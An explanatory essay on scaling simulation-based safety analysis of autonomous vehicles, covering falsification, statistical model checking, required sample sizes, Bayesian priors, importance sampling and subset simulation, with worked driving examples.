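# How simulation-based safety analysis of AI systems can be made to scale

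## What simulation-based safety analysis is and why its cost matters

Simulation-based safety analysis means running a model of a system many times inside a model of its surroundings, checking each run against a precise rule, and inferring from the results how safe the system is. Engineers apply it mainly to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something that moves, such as a car, aircraft, drone or robot. They use it because tests on real roads and in real airspace are slow and can hurt people, and because software that contains large neural networks is hard to verify with the mathematical proofs that work for simpler programs. But the analysis can take a lot of computing time, because realistic simulations run slowly and a convincing safety claim can need a great many of them. Engineers may also have to start again when the software or the road layout changes.

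In *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia (2024) use a small example that has most of the difficulties. Two simulated cars drive through a city. The front car, Leader, drives down a straight road that curves at its end into an intersection, where it turns left, turns right or goes straight with equal probability. The rear car, Follower, must follow it and stay between 5 and 15 metres behind throughout. Both cars rely on learned components, including computer vision, and each of the three roads beyond the intersection contains an object meant to confuse the vision. The cars' starting positions and the objects' positions and colours vary from run to run.

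### System, environment, specification

Any verification problem has three inputs, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write as S, E and Φ: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the system should have. A verifier takes the three and returns yes or no. A no normally comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails. If Follower is the system, then S covers its vision, its controller and the mechanics of the car, while E covers the roads, the distracting objects and Leader. Φ is the rule about the gap. In metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities behave over time, it reads

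□ (distance ≥ 5 ∧ distance ≤ 15)

where the box means "at every moment".

In simulation, a *scenario* describes the system's environment, usually with probabilities for the starting conditions and for what other road users do. A *run*, or *trace*, is one simulated execution of the system in a scenario, recorded step by step. The *specification* is Φ written precisely enough that every run either satisfies or violates it. A run in which the gap shrinks to 4.9 metres for a tenth of a second violates this specification, regardless of how the rest of the drive goes.

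The gap rule is *memoryless*, or Markovian, so a checker can apply it at each moment from the current state alone. Many sensible rules also depend on earlier states. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) test a rule that forbids a car from staying below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps, which requires the checker to count how many steps in a row the car has been below the threshold.

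The gap rule also doesn't refer to cameras or neural networks. Seshia and colleagues advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole system in this way and to do without an exact specification for the network. Nobody knows how to write a formal definition of "pedestrian" for a vision module to satisfy, whereas a minimum distance between a moving car and everything else is easy to state. However, it is hard to check a component separately when nobody can say precisely what it should do.

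### Why proof usually stops short

A proof would establish safety for every possible run, but it requires the analyst to reason about the system's internal workings. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a black box as a system whose model is either unknown or "too complex to explicitly reason about". Large neural networks usually meet the second condition, because their developers can read every weight but have no practical way to derive a guarantee about behaviour from the weights.

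Tools that work from a network's weights have improved, and an annual competition shows roughly what they can do. The winner of the main track in 2026 settled 3,164 questions, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Yet Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". One of the benchmark networks has 138 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. But the questions are often narrow, such as whether a classifier gives the same answer when the pixels of one particular image change very slightly. Vision transformers have a more complicated architecture, and full-sized ones are so hard to verify that the benchmark's designers cut the networks down to about 70,000 parameters. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust,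 a leading tool reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 questions.

A drive is harder to verify than a single image because the network's output moves the car, which changes the next image, and this loop repeats until the drive ends. The competition does include control tasks with this loop, but their states have between two and six dimensions. With camera images in the loop, verification "remains difficult to scale", according to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025).

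The environment also makes verification difficult. The classical approach lets the environment do anything within stated limits and tries to prove that the property holds in every case. Seshia and colleagues point out that in traffic, such a loose model produces many spurious failures. If Leader may brake or swerve in any way that physics allows, some sequence of moves will probably break the 15-metre limit or the 5-metre one, and the analyst learns nothing about ordinary driving. There is also a theoretical barrier, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches can reach a given state, even when the motion is linear.

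Proof works better when the network is small and the question is well chosen. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained steering networks in a driving simulator and then applied bound propagation, which takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that the output cannot leave. At each camera position they took one clear image and one with fog, night or low sun, and bounded the steering for every blend of the two, which no finite set of test drives could cover. But the calculation needs more computation as the network grows, so they had to distil large networks into small ones of about 5,000 to 100,000 neurons, which only steer, at a constant 20 miles per hour. The blends are also made by mixing pixels, so they may differ from what a camera would record in thinner fog. Ghalan and colleagues present the method as a complement to simulation.

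### Finding failures and estimating their probability

An analyst can run a system in simulation even without being able to reason about its internals. Scenic, one of two tools that recur in this work, is a programming language for describing scenarios. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains it in detail. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over situations and over how the other agents behave. For example, `Range(20, 40)` can place a car at a random distance of 20 to 40 metres ahead. Each sample from the program gives one concrete situation to simulate. Scenic connects to several driving simulators, including CARLA and MetaDrive.

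*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit of the same name built around such programs. The toolkit takes as input a system that a simulator can run, a model of the environment and a specification. It samples situations, runs them in the simulator, scores the resulting traces and records violations in a table for later analysis.

An analyst can use these tools for two different tasks. One is *falsification*, the search for a run that violates the specification. If x stands for everything that varies between runs (the starting positions, the colour of the object, Leader's turn) and f(x) for the resulting trace, the task is to find an x for which f(x) breaks the rule. A monitor can score how close each run came to failing, and the search can steer towards low scores. For the gap rule, a natural score is the smallest value that distance − 5 or 15 − distance takes at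 any point in the run. A score of 0.3 means the car came within 30 centimetres of a violation, and a negative score means it committed one.

Dreossi and colleagues tried a guided search of this kind on a car that had to change lanes around a disabled vehicle and some traffic cones. They allowed small changes to the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the disabled vehicle, and the test car's speed and reaction time. They found that when the disabled vehicle was orange, the neural network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the car began its lane change too late and crashed.

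One such run shows that the system does not always obey its rule, at least in the simulator. A search that finds no failures establishes much less. *Part-X*, a paper on a search method with probabilistic guarantees, describes ordinary falsification methods as best-effort and unsuitable for certification, because they give no assurance that failures are absent once the test budget is used up. The analyst also can't treat the share of failing runs in a guided search as the system's failure rate, because the search targets failures and so produces a larger share of them than ordinary use would.

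*Statistical model checking* deals with the question of how often. The analyst draws N independent runs according to the scenario's own probabilities, marks each run 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not, and takes the average:

p̂ = (number of runs that satisfy Φ) / N

Each mark is like the toss of a coin that lands on "safe" with unknown probability p, so ordinary statistics give the likely distance between p̂ and p. For a safety claim, the useful result is a *lower confidence bound*, a value that p exceeds at a stated confidence. For example, an analyst might conclude with 95 percent confidence that Follower keeps the gap on more than 97 percent of drives. If a regulator has already set a threshold, the analyst can test directly whether p is above it, with agreed limits on the chances of wrongly passing or wrongly failing the system.

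Legay and Delahaye (2010) explain in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method only requires a system that can be executed, so it works on black boxes. They also note that the guarantee is only probabilistic and that high accuracy requires a very large sample. Everything uncertain in the scenario also needs a probability. If nobody knows how likely Leader is to turn left, there is no single p to estimate. The bound applies only to the scenario that produced the runs, so if orange cars are more common on the road than in the program, the true failure rate could be higher than the bound suggests.

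### Why whole-system runs are expensive, and how to split them

In *whole-system*, or monolithic, analysis, the complete car drives the complete scenario in every run, and the analyst uses only the end result. This wastes computation for Leader and Follower. Every run begins on the straight road, where, as Yalcinkaya and colleagues observe, nothing interesting happens. The simulator has to compute that stretch again each time to reach the intersection.

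Changes to the scenario or the system add to the waste. Pomalapally and colleagues note that statistical model checking typically has to start again whenever the scenario changes, even when the new scenario shares most of its road with the old one. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that any change to the system invalidates all earlier whole-system tests, and that developers may retrain learned components often.

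The alternative is *compositional analysis*, in which the analyst studies parts separately and combines the results by a stated rule. One can divide the scenario, so that the straight road and each branch of the intersection become *primitive scenarios* and a drive through several of them is a *composite scenario*. Follower's speed and its distance behind Leader on reaching the intersection vary from run to run. The probability distribution of the states in which one stage ends and the next begins is the *interface distribution*, and the starting states used to test the next stage have to match it. If Follower usually arrives 14 metres behind, a test of the intersection that starts every run at 10 metres will give the wrong answer.

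An analyst can also divide the system into components, such as perception, control and brakes, and give each one a *contract*, a guarantee about its behaviour that holds under stated assumptions. In an example from Vin and colleagues, a laser sensor has a guaranteed limit on its error when there is no rain or snow. The analyst can rely on that guarantee and use the simulation budget to test bad weather.

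### The argument that analysis must be compositional

Engineers were splitting verification problems into parts long before cars used neural networks, but it was unclear whether this approach would work for AI systems. In the October 2017 revision of a paper first published in July 2016, Seshia and colleagues wrote that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems, but "we do not as yet have such theories for AI-based systems".

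By 2022 the same three authors were calling compositional reasoning essential for scaling formal methods to large systems. The main obstacle they identified was that verifying parts separately requires a specification for each part, and a complete one may be impossible to write for a perception module. This obstacle follows from their own advice about specifications. They suggested deriving constraints on the component from the rule for the whole system.

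In a 2024 position paper, Yalcinkaya and colleagues argue that analysts need simulation because learned models are so complex that the systems must be treated as black boxes. High confidence takes many long simulations, so they consider it important to exploit the fact that large scenarios consist of smaller ones. Pomalapally and colleagues make nearly the same argument in October 2026 and credit Seshia and colleagues with advocating this compositional approach. Researchers outside this group, which is centred on Berkeley, share the concern about scale. Corso and colleagues, at Stanford and NASA, devote a section of their survey to decomposition because search algorithms often cope badly with large state spaces.

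Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers need strong evidence of safety before they deploy a system that can do harm.
2. For a black-box system, that evidence must come largely from simulation.
3. Simulating the whole system cannot supply enough of it at an affordable cost.
4. Analysing parts and combining the results can.

Vin and colleagues illustrate the demand for strong evidence with a hypothetical regulator who requires an emergency braking system to stay at least x metres from the car ahead in at least y percent of cases, with confidence z. The manufacturer must show that the system meets this requirement before the car goes on the road. How hard this is depends on x, y and z, and on whether the regulator would accept a limited release under close supervision.

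The case for simulation assumes that the alternatives are weak. Road testing looks impractical for rare events. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres to show an improvement on a highway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. The case for simulation would be weaker if proof methods improved, or if the simulator resembled the road too poorly for its results to be valid.

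Whether whole-system simulation is enough depends on how many runs a claim needs, how much computation each run takes, and how far better sampling can reduce the total. The case for decomposition depends on whether the parts take less computation to analyse than the whole, and on how much error combining the results introduces.

These premises also don't justify the word "must". If all four are true, decomposition can deliver the evidence and plain repetition of whole-system runs cannot. But showing that decomposition is *necessary* requires premise 3 to hold for every way of using whole-system runs, including the most efficient ones. Much weaker premises would support the more modest conclusion that decomposition often saves simulation time.

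## Working out how many runs a safety claim needs

Before starting the simulator, an analyst can work out how many runs a safety claim needs. The number depends mostly on how rare the failure has to be, and less on how confident the regulator wants to be.

### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose a regulator will accept Follower if it breaks the gap rule on fewer than a fraction q of drives. The analyst simulates n drives, drawn independently from the scenario, and Follower keeps the gap on all of them. If its true failure probability were q, each drive would be safe with probability 1 − q, and all n would be safe with probability

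(1 − q)ⁿ

A car that failed more often than q would be even less likely to produce a clean record. So the analyst picks n large enough to bring this number down to some small value a. A car that fails at rate q or worse then has at most a chance a of passing, and a clean record supports the claim "below q" at confidence 1 − a. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − q)

For 95 percent confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(0.05) is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so the claim needs roughly 3/q clean runs. A limit of one failure in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence to 99 percent increases the number of runs by only about half, while making the limit ten times stricter increases it tenfold.

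If Follower fails once in those 2,995 drives, the claim no longer holds at 95 percent. The analyst then needs the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the exact binomial formula. After k failures in n runs, it is the value of q that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = a

It is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is a. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one above. The one-in-a-thousand claim needs about 4,740 runs with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The analyst has to settle the test plan beforehand, because extending the test every time it falls short gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

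### Estimating the probability itself

Sometimes the analyst wants to know the probability p of a safe run to within some margin e, whatever it turns out to be. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed share p̂ is off by e or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a gives n ≥ ln(2/a) / (2e²). A margin of one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 runs, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

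Hoeffding's inequality is convenient for planning because it holds for every value of p and also applies to scores between 0 and 1, such as a scaled distance to the nearest violation. But it doesn't account for how little results vary when nearly every run is safe, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. After 2,995 clean runs, its one-sided version gives an upper bound of about 2.2 percent on the failure probability, while Clopper–Pearson gives one just under 0.1 percent. Lowering Hoeffding's bound to 0.1 percent would take about 1.5 million runs. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better choice for pass-or-fail results with few failures.

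Both methods assume that the runs are independent. A simulator can ensure this by drawing each run afresh, but miles that one car drives on the same afternoon share the weather and the traffic. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for correlation between runs by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another. Rare-event methods can need far fewer runs than these formulas suggest, because they produce dangerous runs more often than the scenario's own probabilities would and then correct for the difference.

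### What the formulas give for driving

The best-known application is Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Driving to Safety* treats each mile as one run and estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match human drivers. The benchmark is the 2013 American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance depends on what the developer wants to show. All the figures below are for 95 percent confidence.

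| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than this, given a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than this, if it is in fact 20 percent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

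The 275 million miles comes from applying the 3/q rule to deaths. The 8.8 billion comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate, because the precision of a rate depends on how many failures the analyst has seen. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, and cars as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many.

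The test needs 11 billion miles partly because safer cars could do badly in a shorter one by chance. If the cars really are 20 percent safer, a test of 5 billion miles has only an even chance of showing it, while 11 billion miles raise the chance to 80 percent. If the cars are only 5 percent safer, an 80 percent chance requires 215 billion miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and list simulation among the methods that might help.

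At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles takes 11 million hours to drive. A thousand simulators running in real time would finish in about 15 months, and a large company could afford more than a thousand. The same simulators would need 50 years to cover 11 billion miles. So for one fixed version of a car, whole-system simulation could cover the smaller distance at a high but not absurd price. This calculation doesn't show whether deaths in the simulator are a good guide to deaths on the road.

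### Arguments that statistical validation is infeasible

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that the statistical approach is infeasible even for a claim as simple as one accident in N hours. They propose a formal model of careful driving instead. All three work at Mobileye, which develops driving systems.

By their lemma, an event with probability q below 0.1 has at least an exp(−2) chance, about 13.5 percent, of never appearing in 1/q independent samples. The proof raises both sides of the inequality 1 − q ≥ exp(−2q), which holds in this range, to the power 1/q. The corollary compares a car that has accidents with probability q to a car that never has any. With at least the same 13.5 percent probability, a deterministic validation procedure given only 1/q samples cannot tell the two cars apart, because both have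 produced a clean record.

The lemma is correct, but it shows only that 1/q samples are too few. By the formula above, 3/q are enough for 95 percent confidence. Whether collecting that many is infeasible depends on the safety target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles per hour, 1/q is then 30 million miles for human-level safety and 30 billion for the stricter target. For human-level safety, 3/q is 90 million miles, which is still far less than RAND's 275 million because one death per million hours at that speed is about three times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A regulator who would accept a car as safe as a human driver would still need a lot of test driving, but the argument doesn't show that this amount is infeasible.

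Targets this strict were already normal in aviation, where civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

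They then ask what a record without failures is worth to someone with no prior opinion. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so an observer who wants even odds of another billion hours without failure must first see a billion hours without failure.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies of the system on test at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

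Butler and Finelli also considered a way round the problem, which is to test components separately and multiply their failure probabilities. Anyone who does this has to justify assuming that the components fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions, so tests of three moderately reliable versions would be enough to show that the system is extremely reliable. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Directly checking that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

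These results assumed expensive hardware running in real time. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. They also calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing for the same requirement. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. By the time Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), computers had become cheap enough for very extensive simulated testing. They thought the main doubt would then be about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run has passed. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other people had read into the 1993 paper, since the feasible claim depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

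### Combinations of conditions and long drives

Varying more factors also increases the number of runs needed. If ten factors in Leader and Follower's city, such as rain, light, road surface and the colour of the distracting object, have five settings each, trying every combination once takes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, runs. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand within every combination takes 2,995 clean runs for each, or about 29 billion in total.

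This growth affects only some kinds of claim. The formula ln(a)/ln(1 − q) has no term for the number of factors, so an analyst who wants only the average failure rate over the whole scenario needs 2,995 clean runs whether there are two factors or two hundred. This is a strength of statistical model checking that complaints about the huge number of possible situations often overlook.

A low average failure rate can still hide a combination that always causes failure. Suppose Follower always fails in one of the 9.8 million combinations and never in the others. If all are equally likely, the average failure rate is about one in ten million, and random sampling needs about 29 million runs to have a 95 percent chance of hitting the bad combination once. Such faults are realistic. Littlewood and Strigini note that software fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than under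 measurable overload, and the orange car that hid the traffic cones from a neural network is a small example.

Longer drives add cost in a different way. If Follower fails at each intersection with probability r, independently of the others, it fails somewhere on a route of T intersections with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

which is about T × r when r is small. A failure rate of one in a thousand per intersection becomes 2 percent over twenty intersections. To fail on fewer than one drive in a thousand, the car has to fail at fewer than about one intersection in 20,000. The number of whole drives that the analyst must simulate stays at 2,995, but each one takes twenty times as long to compute. An analyst who tests intersections separately gets shorter runs but has to meet the stricter limit at each intersection.

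When software acts many times a second, the allowed probability of failure per input becomes very small. Butler and Finelli's flight computer handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight means a limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

### Why a change to the system undermines the old evidence

The warning from Vin and colleagues that any change invalidates earlier whole-system tests follows from the formulas, because a retrained Follower has its own failure probability and the formulas don't limit how far that may be from the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much less reliable the program may become. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a developer who changes one line of the planning software after driving 30 billion miles, and they conclude that the testing has to start over.

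This is too strong if taken literally, because most edits leave most behaviour unchanged. Renaming a variable, for example, does not produce a new car. But when the system is a black box, the analyst often can't show which behaviour an edit leaves unchanged. This is especially hard after retraining, which may slightly alter the network's output on almost every image.

Whether a developer can repeat the tests for every new version depends on how many runs the claim needs. A developer who releases a version every month can easily repeat 2,995 simulated drives each time, but not a 15-month simulation of 275 million miles, because more than a dozen newer versions would exist before it finished. Contracts between components are meant to let engineers retest only the part that changed.

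Engineers have also tried to carry evidence across versions with reliability growth models, which fit a trend to the failures seen so far and extrapolate it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted eight such models to 51 months of data from Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, with 528 disengagements, occasions on which a human driver took over. After the researchers corrected the models for their past errors, most predicted that the next disengagement would come in about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

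That is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using the models to certify very low failure rates, because a model that has predicted well so far won't reflect a disastrous update until the next failure happens. The models also don't save enough time for ultra-reliable software. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the bug record of one experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, with an expected wait of 340,000 years for the last bug alone.

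### Using what is already known

All the large numbers so far come from treating the test as the only evidence. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) see this as the main weakness of statistical testing, because a designer gets no credit for the structure of the design. For example, the designer of a car would get no credit for a simple emergency brake that engineers have verified separately and that works even when the neural network is wrong.

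Bayesian statistics can take such knowledge into account. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. After k hazardous events in n tests, the parameters become α + k and β + n. If one test is one mile, a prior with α = 1 and β = 100 million counts as 100 million miles already driven without a failure, and RAND's 275 million miles falls to 175 million.

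This method's weakness is that it requires a complete distribution, which few people can defend. An engineer may have grounds for 90 percent confidence that a car meets its design goal, but is unlikely to have grounds for the exact shape of the distribution. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that shape.

Zhao and colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires the engineer to specify much less. The engineer states a goal ε for the failure rate, a confidence θ that the car already meets it, and a lower limit on the failure rate any real car could have. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues prove that this prior puts all its weight on two failure rates.

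For a test without failures, the two rates are ε, with weight θ, and a value just above the claimed limit q, with weight 1 − θ. By Bayes' rule, and with exponentials standing in for the powers, the claim reaches confidence c when

n ≥ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (q − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's question, with a goal a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the engineers are 90 percent confident beforehand that the car meets the goal, 69 million fatality-free miles would show human-level safety at 95 percent confidence, compared with RAND's 275 million. If they are only 10 percent confident, the requirement rises to 476 million. The two approaches require the same mileage when prior confidence is about 50 percent. The comparison is loose because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, while RAND's confidence level describes how often an unsafe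 car would pass the test.

The formula also shows how much the prior contributes. With θ at 95 percent, the logarithm is zero and the car needs no test miles. At 90 percent, the engineers have supplied most of the final confidence before the test begins, so the prior needs at least as much scrutiny as the driving. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found in 1993 that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in that figure from the start.

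In other cases, the conservative method requires more driving than the classical one. As the claimed limit q approaches the goal ε, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the required miles grow without bound. If q is below ε, no amount of failure-free driving is enough, because the engineers have stated no belief about rates that low.

Failures during the test raise the required mileage even more. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises it to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 243 million under the classical method. With 43 deaths, in an example matched to one of RAND's, the figures are 78.9 billion and 4.97 billion. This happens because the worst prior changes once a failure has occurred. Under the new prior, a car that met its goal would be nearly perfect, with one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. Even one death is then strong evidence that the car missed the goal, and it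 takes a very long clean record to outweigh that evidence.

The method helps most when the requirement is moderate and the prior has a solid basis. Zhao and colleagues describe an inspection robot on an offshore rig that has to fail less than once in a thousand miles. With 90 percent prior confidence that the robot meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, instead of 2,995. For cars, they suggest that the prior could come from simulation or from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. If it comes from simulation, the simulated runs need their own sample-size calculation. Zhao and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels that people now want from self-driving cars.

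## Getting more from runs of the whole system

These sample sizes assume that the analyst draws every run from the scenario's own probabilities. If Follower fails on one drive in a million, nearly all the computing time goes into drives without a failure. The analyst can still simulate the complete car in the complete scenario but choose runs that are more likely to fail. This is the most serious alternative to splitting the analysis into parts, because it can cut the number of runs a thousandfold or more and needs no rule for combining partial results.

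### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means drawing runs from a distribution in which dangerous conditions are more common, and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in the original scenario and Q(x) its probability under the new distribution. From N runs, the analyst estimates the failure probability μ as

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × fail(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

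where fail(x) is 1 if the run violates the specification and 0 if it does not.

Suppose Leader brakes hard on one drive in 10,000, and Follower breaks the gap rule on a tenth of those drives and on no others. The failure probability is one in 100,000. Plain sampling takes about 10 million drives to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10 percent, so the estimate is typically off by about a tenth of the true value. If the analyst makes Leader brake hard on half the drives, one drive in 20 fails. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate averages 0.05 × 0.0002, which is again one in 100,000. About 1,900 drives give the same precision as the 10 million did with plain sampling.

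The estimate is right on average as long as Q gives some chance to every failing run that could occur in the scenario (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). The ideal Q would produce only failing runs, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building this Q requires already knowing μ.

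A poor choice of Q can be worse than plain sampling. Suppose Follower also fails on one in 100,000 ordinary drives, for a reason nobody has thought of, so that the true failure rate is two in 100,000. An analyst who is sure that braking is the problem makes Leader brake hard on all but one drive in 10,000. An ordinary drive now has a weight of nearly 10,000, and only about 100 of a million simulated drives are ordinary. The chance that any of them fails is about one in a thousand, so the analyst almost always reports half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error estimate. If one does fail, it adds a percentage point to the estimated failure rate, which is 500 times the true rate.

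Leaving half the drives ordinary would have kept every weight at or below 2. The unexpected failure would then occur about once in 200,000 drives, so a test of 1,900 drives would still almost certainly miss it.

Long runs make the weights harder to control. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios P/Q for all its random choices. If the altered probabilities increase the average squared weight by 10 percent at each step, independently of the other steps, that average reaches 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, after 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, though a well-designed Q can reduce it.

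### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, each contained in the one before. If F₁ is the most common of these events and Fₘ is the failure itself, then

μ = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake (Zuev, 2015, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*).

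For Follower, the analyst could simulate 5,400 drives and sort them by how close the car came to breaking the gap rule. Perhaps the closest tenth, 540 drives, all came within 2 metres of a violation. The analyst then defines F₁ as coming within 2 metres, with an estimated probability of 0.1. The next step needs 5,400 drives in F₁, and the analyst already has 540. To get the rest, a program makes small random changes to the inputs of a known drive and simulates the result. If the new drive also came within 2 metres, the program keeps it, and otherwise it counts the old drive again. A further acceptance rule, based on how likely the inputs are, makes the collection follow the scenario's probabilities. The closest tenth of the new collection defines F₂, perhaps "within 1.1 metres", and the process continues until the threshold reaches zero.

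Zuev gives the relative standard error of plain sampling as √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)), where μ is the failure probability and N is the number of runs. To estimate a probability of one in a million with a 10 percent error, plain sampling therefore needs about 100 million runs. Subset simulation reaches the same probability in six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. If each level uses N independent runs, its squared relative error is 0.9/(0.1 × N), or 9/N, and the six levels together give about 54/N. A 10 percent error means a squared error of 0.01, so N is 5,400 and the total is 32,400 runs. For a probability of one in a billion, the same calculation gives 72,900 runs, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling.

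The real saving is smaller because the runs after the first level aren't independent. Drives that descend from the same close call resemble one another, so 5,400 of them contain less information than 5,400 independent ones. For a probability of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows 20,000 runs per level, or about 100,000 in total, while the formula for independent runs would give 22,500. The 100,000 runs are still a hundredth of the 10 million that plain sampling would need.

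Subset simulation decomposes the event but not the system. Every run still takes the complete car through the complete scenario, so the analyst needs neither contracts for the components nor interface distributions between stages. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea of subset simulation back to *splitting*, an older technique in which the analyst copies a run once it has reached an intermediate level and continues the copies from there, without simulating the earlier part again.

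### Searches that find failures but give no rate

Optimisation-based falsification uses the same kind of score, but only to steer the search towards a violation. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used this method to look for failures of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in situations reconstructed from real crashes. The search covered 84 percent of the safety-critical cases, more than random testing or a genetic algorithm. This percentage measures the quality of the search, not how often Apollo crashes on the road.

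A search that doesn't account for probability can settle on failures that matter little. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program trained by trial and error learned to stop Apollo by making the fog so dense that the software no longer recognised traffic lights. That is a real weakness, but its importance depends on how often such fog occurs.

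*Adaptive stress testing* takes this into account. A learning program controls the disturbances at each moment, such as Leader's braking or sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it tends to find the most likely failure.

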